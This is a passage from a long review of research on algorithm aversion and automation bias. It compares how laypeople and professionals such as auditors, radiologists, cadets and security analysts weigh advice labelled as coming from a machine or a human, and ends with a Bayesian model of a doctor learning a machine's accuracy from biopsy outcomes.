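In a more recent study, *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked 349 people in the UK to judge whether answers to five economics questions were correct, and paid them £0.50 for each correct judgement. Some people got questions with a clear mathematical answer, and others got questions that called for judgement about policy. Participants read that the answers came from human economists or from AI chatbots, or read nothing about the source. Everyone with the same questions saw the same answers.

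The source made no significant difference for either kind of question. This counts against a strong general aversion, especially since the human sources were experts, but the test could have missed a modest one because each of the main groups had only about 68 people. For the mathematical questions, Antoniou treated the sources as equivalent if they differed by less than 1.5 on a scale from −5 to +5, a generous margin. Her "subjective" questions also had an official right answer, which at least 70% of academic economists agreed on, whereas choosing a partner has no such answer.

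### Objective tasks that nobody can check

Objectivity is easy to confuse with verifiability. An objective task has a measurable right answer, but people may not be able to learn that answer in time to use it.

| Prediction | Measurable right answer? | How soon a person can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight from a photograph | Yes | At once, with a scale |
| The number of people in a crowd photograph | Yes | After some minutes of counting |
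| The level of a stock index in ten years | Yes | In ten years |
| Whether a friend will enjoy a film | No, it is a matter of taste | The same evening, by asking |

In the stock index experiment, both groups could have checked the prediction equally soon, so the difference in their reliance came from what they believed about machines and markets. The experiment therefore does not show that people trust algorithms more when they can check them.

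The distinction matters for engineering, where most questions are objective but many answers take a long time to learn. A prediction of when a weld will crack concerns a physical fact, but the weld may last for thirty years. If consumers' beliefs carry over, engineers should consider a machine suited to making that prediction. But they would be no better able to check it than a prediction about someone's taste in films.

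### Tasks that are hard for the person

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, varied the difficulty of the task in three experiments with 1,500 people in total. Participants guessed how many people were in a photograph, saw advice, and guessed again. The advice came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from "the average guess of 5000 other people". Participants were slower, less confident and less accurate on the hard photographs than on the easy ones.

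In the first experiment, the advice was always the correct number. People gave the algorithm about 0.11 more weight than the crowd on easy photographs and about 0.15 more on hard ones. Difficulty mainly increased people's reliance on advice from both sources. Moving from an easy photograph to a hard one added about 0.13 to the weight they gave the crowd and about 0.17 to the weight they gave the algorithm.

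In the second experiment, 514 people each received advice from both sources. The algorithm's advantage on easy photographs shrank to 0.03, which was not significant, but the small extra preference for it on hard photographs was again about 0.04, as it was in the third experiment.

The third experiment also included bad advice, which was double the true number. People gave bad advice 0.11 less weight than good advice when it came from the crowd, and a little over 0.14 less when it came from the algorithm. Bogert and colleagues conclude that people penalise algorithms more for bad advice. The difference is small and only just significant (p = 0.043), but it is in the same direction as the 2015 results. Participants in this experiment could judge the advice against a photograph, so some could have noticed that a number was absurd, whereas participants in the 2015 experiments learned about errors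 from a list of past results.

Bogert and colleagues' finding can be reconciled with the earlier one that people abandon algorithms when outcomes become less predictable, because the two involve different kinds of difficulty. Counting the heads in a photograph of a dense crowd is hard for a person, but the number is fixed, and a computer might count them perfectly. An unpredictable task is hard for machines too, and even the best one can't reliably give the near-perfect answer that people hope for.

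### Tasks with serious consequences

In *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021), 143 German students played a businessperson choosing between an algorithm and human experts to provide a service. Everyone knew the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. Students earned €4 if the service succeeded. Each student saw one of six services, three of which could do serious harm if they went wrong.

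| Services | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Driving passengers, reading MRI scans, assessing criminal cases | 36 of 71 (51%) |
| Matching couples, choosing recipes, forecasting the weather | 51 of 72 (71%) |

Filiz and colleagues had expected the reverse, since people should take more care over important decisions. They called the result a tragedy because people rejected the better option most often when failure would do the most damage. Confusion about the rules is unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers excluded anyone who twice failed a set of test questions (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023, *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, the published version).

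The 20-point gap is uncertain. With so few students, the data are compatible with a gap of anywhere from about 4 to 36 points. The services also differed in the jobs they replaced. Those with serious consequences replaced drivers, doctors and lawyers, while the others replaced chefs, matchmakers and weather forecasters. Students may have had reasons other than the consequences to want a human, such as believing that a court owes a defendant a human judge or that someone must answer for a misread scan.

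Whatever the service, picking the human experts cost the students 40 cents on average, and there were no real patients or passengers. It therefore cost a student almost nothing to say that doctors should read scans. The experiment shows that the description of a task affects which forecaster people endorse, but it cannot show that a hospital manager would give up ten percentage points of accuracy with real patients at risk.

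Castelo and colleagues also found that consumers rely on algorithms less when more is at stake. But Li, Lai and Wang (2025) pooled 287 comparisons of AI with humans in *From Tools to Agents* and found no significant difference between tasks that could harm other people and tasks that affected only the user. People accepted AI less when the task involved a moral decision or sensitive personal data. The MRI and courtroom scenarios have these features as well as high stakes, and either feature could explain part of what Filiz and colleagues saw.

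### What the pooled studies add

A single experiment can test only a few tasks, so several teams have pooled results from many experiments. They report the results as d, the average response to AI minus the average response to a human, divided by the standard deviation of the responses. A negative d means people preferred the human. If responses follow a bell curve, the average response to AI is lower than about 69% of the responses to a human when d is −0.50, and lower than about 58% when d is −0.20.

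In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 participants and found an average d of −0.21. Li and colleagues found an average of −0.15 from 119,358 participants (95% CI −0.22 to −0.08). Both averages show a slight preference for humans, but the individual effects vary widely. In Li and colleagues' data, a quarter of the effects were below −0.43 and another quarter were above 0.26, so it makes little sense to ask how averse people are to AI in general.

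Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, propose that people prefer AI for a task only when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. Across 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, people favored AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and humans otherwise (d = −0.50).

In the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues break the results down further by splitting the tasks at the median of each feature. The last column shows the range that should contain 80% of the effects in similar new studies.

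| Perceived capability of AI | Need for personal treatment | Average d | Range for new studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | 0.20 | −0.26 to 0.66 |
| Higher | Higher | −0.36 | −0.88 to 0.15 |
| Lower | Higher | −0.40 | −1.15 to 0.35 |
| Lower | Lower | −0.70 | −1.87 to 0.46 |

Most engineering tasks don't require personal treatment, so they belong in the top or bottom row. In those rows, the expected response is mild appreciation if people think the machine is more capable and strong aversion if they don't. But the ranges are so wide that even in the top row a new study could easily find aversion. The two features describe the average of many studies much better than they predict the result of a new one.

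Qin and colleagues also tested whether how logical or emotional a task was could predict appreciation equally well. Thirteen coders rated 93 kinds of decision on how much logical reasoning and emotion they involved. None of the combinations that used these ratings significantly predicted appreciation. For highly analytical tasks with little need for personal treatment, the average d was −0.20. These results limit what one can infer from Castelo and colleagues' distinction. Even when a task calls for analysis, people may not want a machine to do it, since they may still think a human analyst is better.

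Li and colleagues likewise found that perceived capability had the largest effect of any feature of the AI, raising d by 0.48 after allowing for the other features. People were also less accepting of AI that carried out decisions itself than of AI that only advised (a difference in d of 0.34). Explaining how the AI worked had no significant effect, though only 7 of the 287 effects came from studies that gave an explanation.

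These averages may be out of date. Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion had weakened over two decades and was close to zero in the most recent years. Li and colleagues estimate that d rose by 0.02 a year, which would more than cancel their average of −0.15 over ten years. The articles in Qin and colleagues' list date from 2000 to 2022, so their participants were mostly responding to the idea of AI before chatbots were widely used. If perceived capability matters as much as these teams found, responses should have changed as the systems improved.

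The teams also disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues report that people respond more negatively to robots than to plain algorithms, while Qin and colleagues report that appreciation is stronger for robots. The pooled studies differ in tasks, measures and years, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only one thing.

In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments that tried to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23. Changing the context in which people encountered the algorithm had the largest effect, 0.55. The most promising methods they list include telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

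Neither method helps people tell whether the algorithm is right. A more objective description would raise reliance on a bad stock-market model as readily as on a good one. An intervention that reduces aversion could therefore simply produce automation bias, and readers can't tell from an effect size for reliance alone whether it did.

### Stated preferences and paid judgements

Some researchers think much of the conflict comes from how experimenters ask the question. Logg and Schlund argued in 2024 that hypothetical choices tend to produce aversion and real judgements tend to produce appreciation. Someone who imagines being a patient may say she would rather hear from a doctor, while someone whose bonus depends on an estimate may use whatever advice seems accurate.

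The pooled data give this some support. In Li and colleagues' analysis, d was 0.36 higher when participants could earn extra money for performing well. Zehnle and colleagues found smaller effects in studies that were more like real life. Li and colleagues also compared hypothetical with real settings, which is the most direct test, but they classified only 7 of their 287 effects as real. Their estimate of the difference is compatible with a shift of about 0.4 downwards or 0.3 upwards, so it is uninformative.

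"Hypothetical" is also used more broadly in their data than in Logg and Schlund's argument. Seventy-two effects came from studies with extra rewards, and at least 65 of these must be among the 280 classed as hypothetical. A person paid for guessing a song's chart position is making a real judgement, even though nothing outside the experiment depends on it.

Other findings don't fit a simple split between what people say and what they do. After adjusting for other differences between studies, Li and colleagues found lower acceptance of AI in studies that measured behaviour than in those that measured attitudes. Qin and colleagues also found stronger appreciation in attitudes than in behaviour. Results also varied among experiments that paid participants. Filiz and colleagues paid for success, and 39% of their students still chose the worse forecaster, while Antoniou also paid and found no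 aversion.

Paid and unpaid studies also tend to use different tasks. An experimenter can pay for accuracy only if the task has a right answer, so paid tasks tend to be the objective ones that people already consider suitable for machines. Li and colleagues controlled for moral and privacy concerns but not for objectivity, so the task may explain part of the apparent effect of payment. A better test would give people the same task with and without payment, with a realistic human alternative in both cases.

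Paid judgements are still the better evidence about professional use, because an engineer's reliance on a model shows in the estimates she signs off. But these experiments put very little money at stake, and professionals are seldom paid by the accuracy of each estimate. They may care more about being able to defend a decision that turns out badly, and hardly any of these experiments made participants answer to anyone for their judgements.

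### From consumers to experts

Most of these participants were online workers, students or consumers with no special knowledge of the task. Their responses can show how a label or description affects people who have little other information. They can also show how patients or customers may react to a service that uses AI, which matters to a firm deciding what to offer.

An expert is usually the human whom the algorithm might replace, so the 66% who preferred the model to themselves are a closer comparison than the 88% who preferred it to a stranger. But even those participants had no training or reputation to defend. An expert also has her own experience of how hard the task is, and perhaps private information about the case. Being told whether the task suits machines should therefore affect her less than someone who has never done it, although none of these experiments tested that.

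Li and colleagues compared professional with consumer uses of AI and found no significant difference in acceptance. But they compared the settings where AI would be used, such as a court or a home, rather than the people answering, so a student imagining herself as a judge would count as professional use. To find out whether experts respond differently, researchers have to give experts and laypeople the same advice. Logg and colleagues did this in a fourth experiment, where national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either an algorithm or a person.

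## Whether and why professionals discount more than laypeople

Evidence that knowledge can make people less willing to use a good rule is older than the term "algorithm aversion". In *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked people which of three baseball players had won a most-valuable-player award, and gave them a simple rule that picks the winner most of the time. People who knew a great deal about baseball followed the rule less often, were more confident, and got fewer answers right than people who knew a moderate amount.

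Those participants were fans rather than professionals, and the rule was the only advice they received, so they might have ignored a friend's advice just as readily. Logg and colleagues' fourth experiment tested professionals with human as well as machine advice.

### National security professionals

Logg and colleagues compared 70 people who worked in US national security, mostly government employees and contractors, with 301 online workers. Besides expertise, the groups differed in gender and age. All but three of the professionals were men, while about half the online workers were women, and the professionals were seven years older on average. The professionals weren't full-time forecasters. On a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (multiple times a day), their average rating for how often they made forecasts at work was 3.7, compared with 2.3 for the online workers.

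Everyone estimated the weight of the man in the photograph from the earlier experiments and gave probabilities for three events. They then saw advice and could revise their answers. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm. Others read that the advice on the man's weight came from another person and the advice on the events came from the average forecaster in a tournament. The numbers were the same under both labels.

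| Event | Advice | What happened | Error score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No, it sold 76,230 | 0.08 |
| A North American country, the EU or an EU member imposes sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
| The UK formally begins leaving the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes, on 29 March | 0.42 |

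The error score is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is twice the squared difference between the forecast and the result. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for certainty in the wrong answer, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

The online workers gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, as laypeople had in the earlier experiments. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, less than is typical in advice research, and Logg and colleagues describe them as discounting all advice. The groups differed by a fairly large amount in how much advice they took (d = 0.60). They differed less in how they responded to the source label (d = 0.23, p = 0.025), and that difference arose because the professionals did not share the online workers' preference for the algorithm.

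Logg and colleagues also concluded that discounting the algorithm made the professionals less accurate. The two groups did about equally well with advice labelled as human, but the online workers did better than the professionals with advice labelled as algorithmic. This result rests on only three events, and the advice was badly wrong on one of them. Someone who adopted the advice every time would have had an average error score of 0.68, worse than the 0.50 for answering 50% to everything. Moving towards the advice could still help someone whose first forecasts were even worse, but these three events can't show that the professionals were wrong in general to discount it.

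Two of the outcomes were also very close. If the sanctions had come a few days later, the advice on that question would have scored 0.03 instead of 1.55. If Tesla had sold about 3,800 more cars, the advice there would have scored 1.28 instead of 0.08. Recruiting more participants would not have helped, because everyone forecast the same three events.

The finding that professionals give algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople do is better supported, and a similar pattern appears when no machine is involved. Logg and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which experienced attorneys gave advice about likely verdicts less weight than law students did.

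### Engineers and an inaccurate algorithm

The security professionals got no feedback on their forecasts until they had finished. Chacon, Reyes and Kausel (2025), in *Are engineers more likely to avoid algorithms after they see them err?*, followed people for longer. In two studies with 427 participants in total, engineers and non-engineers predicted exchange rates or maximum temperatures over nine days, with advice from a human or an algorithm. The algorithm was inaccurate, and engineers used it less and less. How participants' use of advice changed over time depended on both the source of the advice and whether they were engineers.

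Using a bad algorithm less each day is sensible, so by that standard the engineers learned correctly and the non-engineers are the concern. But the source of the advice also mattered. If the engineers abandoned the algorithm faster than equally inaccurate human advice, they showed algorithm aversion as defined here. They could have been right to use the algorithm less and still have been too lenient with the human.

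An experiment could separate learning from aversion by giving some engineers an algorithm that is usually accurate but occasionally makes a large error. Engineers who learn from its record would keep using it, while those who can't tolerate a machine's mistakes would drop it.

The tasks involved exchange rates and temperatures rather than engineering, so the result concerns the kind of people who become engineers, or how their training teaches them to treat errors. It doesn't show how a structural engineer would treat a bad stress prediction. The groups were also fairly small, with about 53 people in each of the eight combinations of study, source of advice and kind of participant, if participants were evenly divided.

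### Auditors and the firm's specialists

Auditors are the clearest case of professionals discounting a machine in their own field. When a bank estimates its future losses on bad loans, its auditors often ask specialists in their own firm for an independent figure. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's estimate and varied whether the evidence came from a human specialist or the firm's AI system.

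The 2019 working paper *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* describes the experiment, whose participants were 170 senior associates at the four largest accounting firms, with four years' experience on average. They read that a bank had probably overstated its earnings by $28 million, and recommended how much of this to correct. The bank's managers did not want to correct any of it. In some versions the managers had valued the collateral by applying market data uniformly, and in others they had relied on loan officers' judgement.

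| How the bank made its estimate | Average correction, human specialist | Average correction, AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform use of market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Loan officers' judgement | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

When the bank's method looked systematic, auditors corrected 71% of the discrepancy if a human specialist had found it and 40% if the AI had. When the bank relied on judgement, the source made no significant difference. The auditors had little reason to think the AI less reliable, since both versions described the evidence's accuracy in the same words and said the firm approved of the source. Auditors gave the human specialist and the AI similar ratings when asked whether their firm considered the source credible.

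The bank's more systematic method deserved little extra confidence. Its managers had used only the two most favourable of three property price indices, and the researchers kept the resulting figures and the potential for bias the same in both versions. Auditors rated the bank's evidence more highly when the method was systematic, whichever source contradicted it, but this higher opinion significantly reduced their corrections only when that source was the AI.

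The evidence that the effect of source depends on the bank's method is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers excluded 29 auditors who could not correctly recall the source of the evidence or the bank's method. With those auditors included, the interaction between source and method was no longer significant, even by the researchers' one-sided test (p = 0.16). Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, so the experiment mostly shows how auditors respond to AI when they have not used it in an audit before.

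Commerford and Holman (2022) later tested whether explaining the evidence makes a difference, in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*. In their experiment, 98 audit managers considered an insurer that had set aside $560 million for claims, while the firm's specialist estimated $588 million. The specialist's report either briefly outlined its method or also gave the specific factors behind its forecast of how much people would drive.

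| Specialist's explanation | Average correction, human specialist | Average correction, AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | $19.2 million | $12.8 million |
| Fuller | $15.7 million | $16.7 million |

Managers again gave the AI's evidence less weight than the human's when they saw the brief report, but treated the two alike when they saw the fuller one. Nearly half of the change came from managers relying less on the human's evidence, so the fuller report seems to have made them judge both kinds of evidence on their content. But neither the increase in reliance on the AI nor the decrease in reliance on the human was statistically significant at the usual level. The fuller report appears to have narrowed the gap, but the cause is still uncertain.

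Auditors may also care whether a machine can improve. Gies College of Business (2025) describes another study, by Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford, in which auditors' reliance on an AI depended on how their firm described the AI's adaptability. Laypeople in the 2015 experiments likewise expected people to learn from mistakes more than a model would.

### West Point cadets

The military worries that soldiers will ignore a good targeting system or obey a bad one. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shapes of its wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could change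 their answer.

Cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public did, whatever the source of the advice. They switched in 8.5% of cases when told the advisor had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. Whether the advisor was an AI or a human made no significant difference to them. It is sensible to judge advice by how well tested the advisor is rather than by whether it is human, though in this experiment the tested advisors were wrong as often as the untested ones.

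Kahn and colleagues then looked at the easier rounds, where a participant could check the AI's answer against a guide to the aircraft. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. They rejected correct advice in 44.4%, almost the same as the public's 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone than the public to automation bias but just as prone to algorithm aversion.

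The figures for rejecting correct advice are a poor measure of aversion, because they appear to include rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The study's design would produce about 520 easy rounds with AI advice for the cadets, and the analysis includes 516. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI confirm it and kept her answer would count as rejecting correct advice, because she didn't switch. This would explain why the figures are so high and nearly the same in both groups.

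The result for wrong advice holds despite this problem. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of being misled, compared with 18.2% for the public, in Kahn and colleagues' statistical model, which adjusts for sex, age, knowledge of AI and accuracy in practice rounds. But the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used AI tools and seen them make mistakes. The researchers credit military education, including training with AI, but acknowledge that they can't prove it was the cause.

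### Radiologists and admissions officers

Two larger studies observed professionals making familiar decisions about real cases. Neither offered equivalent human advice or included laypeople, so they can't isolate distrust of machines.

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays. Each radiologist worked with four sets of information: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, the X-ray with an AI's predictions, and all three. The AI was trained on 224,316 X-rays and was not given the histories. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists.

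In the August 2026 version of the paper, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their average performance. They did take the predictions into account, since their estimates moved towards the AI's. The predictions improved performance when the AI was confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own reading, but worsened the performance of those who were confident.

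To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how each radiologist combined the two sources:

log odds of disease after seeing the AI = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Someone who combines the evidence perfectly gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and her own (d), and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new to her. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading (b was smaller than d). They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

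A made-up case shows how these mistakes interact. A radiologist's own reading puts the odds of pneumonia at 1 to 3, or 25%. If the AI's prediction were all new information, it would multiply those odds by 6. But much of it rests on a shadow she has already taken into account, so she should multiply them only by 2, which gives 40%. If she treats the prediction as new and gives it full weight, she gets 67%. If she treats it as new but gives it half weight (b = ½), she multiplies the odds by the square root of 6 and gets 45%. Her discounting cancels most of her double counting, so persuading her to trust the AI more would make her estimate less accurate.

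In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied admissions officers at a selective US university. Two models with similar overall accuracy had each scored 19,545 applicants from 1 to 10, and the researchers chose at random which model's score the officers saw. For the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

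The officers may have been using the scores. The data are compatible with no effect, but also with an increase of about one percentage point in the admission rate. Since only about 4% of the applicants on whom the models disagreed got in, that increase would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The two scores were also often only one point apart, and the university had introduced them to help officers direct their attention, not to recommend decisions.

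Officers who gave the scores little weight may have had good reason. They had recommendation letters that the models lacked, and the models predicted whom the university would admit, based on its past choices. There was no independent right answer to show whether an officer who followed the score would have chosen better. Lee and colleagues point out that their measure shows whether a score changes decisions but can't show whether it should.

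### Professionals who follow machines too readily

Professionals do not always discount machines, since mammography studies show that wrong advice can do them a great deal of harm. The Radiological Society of North America describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with an AI's help. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports the results.

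| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice best, and they did no worse than the others when the advice was right. This is what one would hope for from experts, and it differs from discounting all of the AI's advice. They may just read mammograms better, since someone who can see that a mammogram is normal doesn't need a general rule about whether to trust AI. But even these radiologists got more than half their ratings wrong when the AI was wrong.

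In another study, readers detected 71% of cancers without misleading advice, but when an AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer, they detected 39% and spent less time looking at the cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Giving their own opinion first may not protect radiologists much. In an experiment covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, they followed deliberately altered AI advice in 36% of cases when they saw it before deciding and 34% when they saw it afterwards.

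A profession has no fixed level of trust in machines. Radiologists gave an AI too little weight in one experiment and followed bad advice in others.

### Why professionals might discount advice

Overconfidence is the best-supported explanation. The baseball experts were more confident and less accurate than people who knew less. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, although only 16% of them thought it was inaccurate, and its predictions did the most harm when the radiologists were confident. Like the fact-checkers in earlier research, they seem to have overrated their own evidence more than they distrusted the machine's. Overconfidence should reduce reliance on both human and machine advice, which is also consistent with the results for the security professionals.

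Those professionals may also have a general habit of discounting advice. People employed for their judgement get used to relying on it. The attorneys gave advice less weight than law students did, which suggests that the habit isn't specific to computers. The cadets, too, changed their answers less than the public did after advice from either source. But calling this a habit describes the behaviour more than it explains it, since people could acquire the habit through overconfidence or through years of being right.

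Experts often believe they have private information, and sometimes they do. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood, and a note that the patient has no cough makes cancer more likely. Clinical histories improved the radiologists' performance, but the panel that defined the right answers had also read them, which could make the histories look more valuable than they are. The security professionals may have thought they knew something special about cyber sanctions. They had no such reason to ignore advice on a stranger's weight, so comparing the two tasks could show whether private information mattered. Logg and colleagues chose the tasks because they differed in the expertise they required, but their main test combines all four.

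Accountability could make professionals discount algorithms more or less. An auditor may find it easier to explain to an unhappy client why a human specialist disagrees than why a computer does, especially when the client has a tidy, documented method. The fuller explanation in the second audit experiment would have given the auditor something to tell the client. However, in their review of possible causes, *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) also mention employees who defer to an algorithm to escape the personal consequences of a mistake. None of the experiments here varied whether people had to justify their decisions, so accountability remains a plausible guess.

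Meehl suspected that experts rejected formulas because they feared for their jobs and their self-image, and Sunstein and Gaffe also list skilled workers' reluctance to defer. If a machine threatens professionals' standing more than a colleague does, they should discount its advice more than the colleague's. The security professionals discounted both, which counts against this explanation in their case. The auditors discounted the machine more, but the AI in their experiment replaced the valuation specialist rather than the auditor. The threat to their own standing therefore doesn't explain their resistance, unless they saw the AI as a first step towards replacing them too.

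Less tolerance for machine error can explain only how people behave after they see errors. It may apply to the engineers, whose use of a bad algorithm fell over nine days. It can't explain the behavior of the auditors or the security professionals, who had seen no errors from the machine, unless they already had a low opinion of computers.

### Separating distrust of machines from distrust of advice

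Testing whether experts have a special distrust of machines requires at least four groups, because professionals and laypeople must each be split between those told the advice comes from a human and those told the same advice comes from a machine. The invented weights below show two ways professionals could differ from laypeople.

| Group | Weight on human advice | Weight on machine advice |
|---|---|---|
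| Laypeople | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Professionals who discount all advice by half | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Professionals who discount only the machine by half | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Both groups of professionals give the machine's advice a weight of 0.20, half what laypeople give it. An experimenter who tested only machine advice couldn't distinguish the two groups and might call both averse to algorithms. Testing human advice as well shows that only the professionals in the bottom row trust the machine less than a person.

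Even with all four groups, the usual statistical test can mislead. Laypeople give machine advice 0.10 more weight than human advice, and professionals who discount all advice by half give it 0.05 more. With enough participants, a researcher would conclude from the test that expertise reduces the preference for machines. But both groups give machine advice a third more weight than human advice. The difference between the two labels in Logg and colleagues' experiment could have arisen this way, so researchers should compare the ratios as well as the gaps.

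The experiments with security professionals, engineers and cadets all compared human with machine advice and professionals with laypeople. The research on auditors compared the two kinds of advice but included no laypeople, so it shows that professionals can discount a machine's advice, but not that they do so more than laypeople. A lay comparison would be awkward anyway, because few laypeople could assess a bank's loan losses.

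Comparing the same professionals inside and outside their field might be better. If security analysts discount advice on sanctions but accept it on car sales, their expertise is a likely reason. If they discount both equally, it probably has more to do with the kind of people they are. This also avoids comparing men in their forties who work for the government with online workers, who differ from them in many other ways.

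Professionals are expensive to recruit, so it makes sense for each to judge many cases under several conditions, as the radiologists did. Researchers could ask for a first estimate and a confidence rating before showing the advice, and tell some participants that they will have to defend their answers to a senior colleague. If confident professionals discounted both human and machine advice, that would point to overconfidence. If only those who had to defend their answers discounted the machine's advice more than a person's, that would point to accountability.

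The advice should sometimes be wrong, and the professionals should sometimes have facts that the advisor lacks. Otherwise an expert who ignores all advice would look the same as one with a good reason to ignore a particular piece of it.

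## What an expert can learn about a machine from outcomes

Learning outcomes may not correct an expert's opinion of a machine. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) presents a mathematical model of an expert who has no dislike of machines and revises her opinion by the rules of probability whenever she learns an outcome. In this model, she may go on overruling a better machine forever, or become certain that a worse machine is better than she is.

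### A doctor, a machine and a biopsy

In the main example, a doctor decides for one patient after another whether to do a biopsy. She judges whether each patient has cancer, and the machine gives a second reading. She knows how accurate she is, but not which of two types of machine she has. When they disagree, she should follow the machine if it is the better type and her own judgment if it is the worse type.

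The expert's belief is the probability she gives to the machine being the better type. For each patient, she combines her own reading with the machine's, giving the machine's more weight the higher her belief, and does a biopsy if cancer seems likely enough. The biopsy shows whether the machine was right, and she updates her belief. Without a biopsy, she never learns whether the patient had cancer, and her belief doesn't change. Because the stakes are high, she always does what seems best for the current patient and never orders a biopsy just to test the machine.

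The update is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of belief ÷ (1 − belief):

new log-odds = old log-odds + log(chance of this reading from the better type ÷ chance of it from the worse type)

Both probabilities are conditional on the biopsy result. Each biopsy therefore moves her log-odds a step up or down, and over many patients the log-odds follow a random walk.

Suppose that the doctor is right 85% of the time, the better type of machine 90% and the worse type 80%, for patients with and without cancer alike. A correct reading is 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125 times as likely from the better type, so it multiplies her odds that the machine is the better type by 1.125. A wrong reading is half as likely from the better type, so it halves those odds. One error therefore cancels about six correct readings, so some of the sharp loss of confidence people show after seeing an algorithm err is justified.

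Suppose also that she does a biopsy whenever a patient's chance of cancer is above the average for her patients. Then she follows the machine's reading when her belief is above 50% and her own when it is below. With other numbers, there is also a middle range of belief in which she does a biopsy only if both readings are positive, or does one if either is positive.

### Which outcomes she sees

| Doctor's reading | Machine's reading | She trusts herself | She needs both | She needs either | She trusts the machine |
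|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Cancer | Biopsy, seen | Biopsy, seen | Biopsy, seen | Biopsy, seen |
| Cancer | No cancer | Biopsy, seen | No biopsy, unseen | Biopsy, seen | No biopsy, unseen |
| No cancer | Cancer | No biopsy, unseen | No biopsy, unseen | Biopsy, seen | Biopsy, seen |
| No cancer | No cancer | No biopsy, unseen | No biopsy, unseen | No biopsy, unseen | No biopsy, unseen |

The feedback is selective in every column, but it is more misleading in some than in others. When she trusts herself, her own reading determines who gets a biopsy. Among those patients, she can check the machine's negative readings as well as its positive ones, so she can judge its accuracy on them fairly. If she trusts the machine instead, only the patients it reads as positive get a biopsy, so she sees the cancers it finds and its false alarms, but not the healthy patients it correctly clears or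 the cancers it misses.

Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients, 20 of whom have cancer, and trusts a machine of the better type throughout. On average, the machine finds 18 of the cancers and raises 8 false alarms. If she sees only those outcomes, the 18 successes multiply her odds that the machine is the better type by about 8, and the 8 errors divide them by 256, so the odds fall by a factor of about 31. If she also saw the outcomes for the 72 healthy patients it cleared and the 2 cancers it missed, her odds would instead rise about 39-fold.

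Her belief eventually drops below 50%, and she goes back to her own reading. She then scores the machine fairly again. Her odds roughly triple with every 100 patients until she trusts it again, and then the false alarms once more outweigh the successes.

### Where her belief ends up

What happens in the long run depends on how common cancer is. De Véricourt and Gurkan find the dividing line by asking when the average step is zero for a doctor who trusts the machine:

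share with cancer × hit rate × log(1.125) = share without cancer × false-alarm rate × log(2)

The line falls at about 40% of patients for the better type, which has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and at about 60% for the worse type, which has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2.

| Machine's true type | Share of patients with cancer | The doctor's belief in the long run |
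|---|---|---|
| Better | Above 40% | She becomes certain that it is better |
| Better | 40% or less | She hesitates forever |
| Worse | 60% or less | She becomes certain that it is worse |
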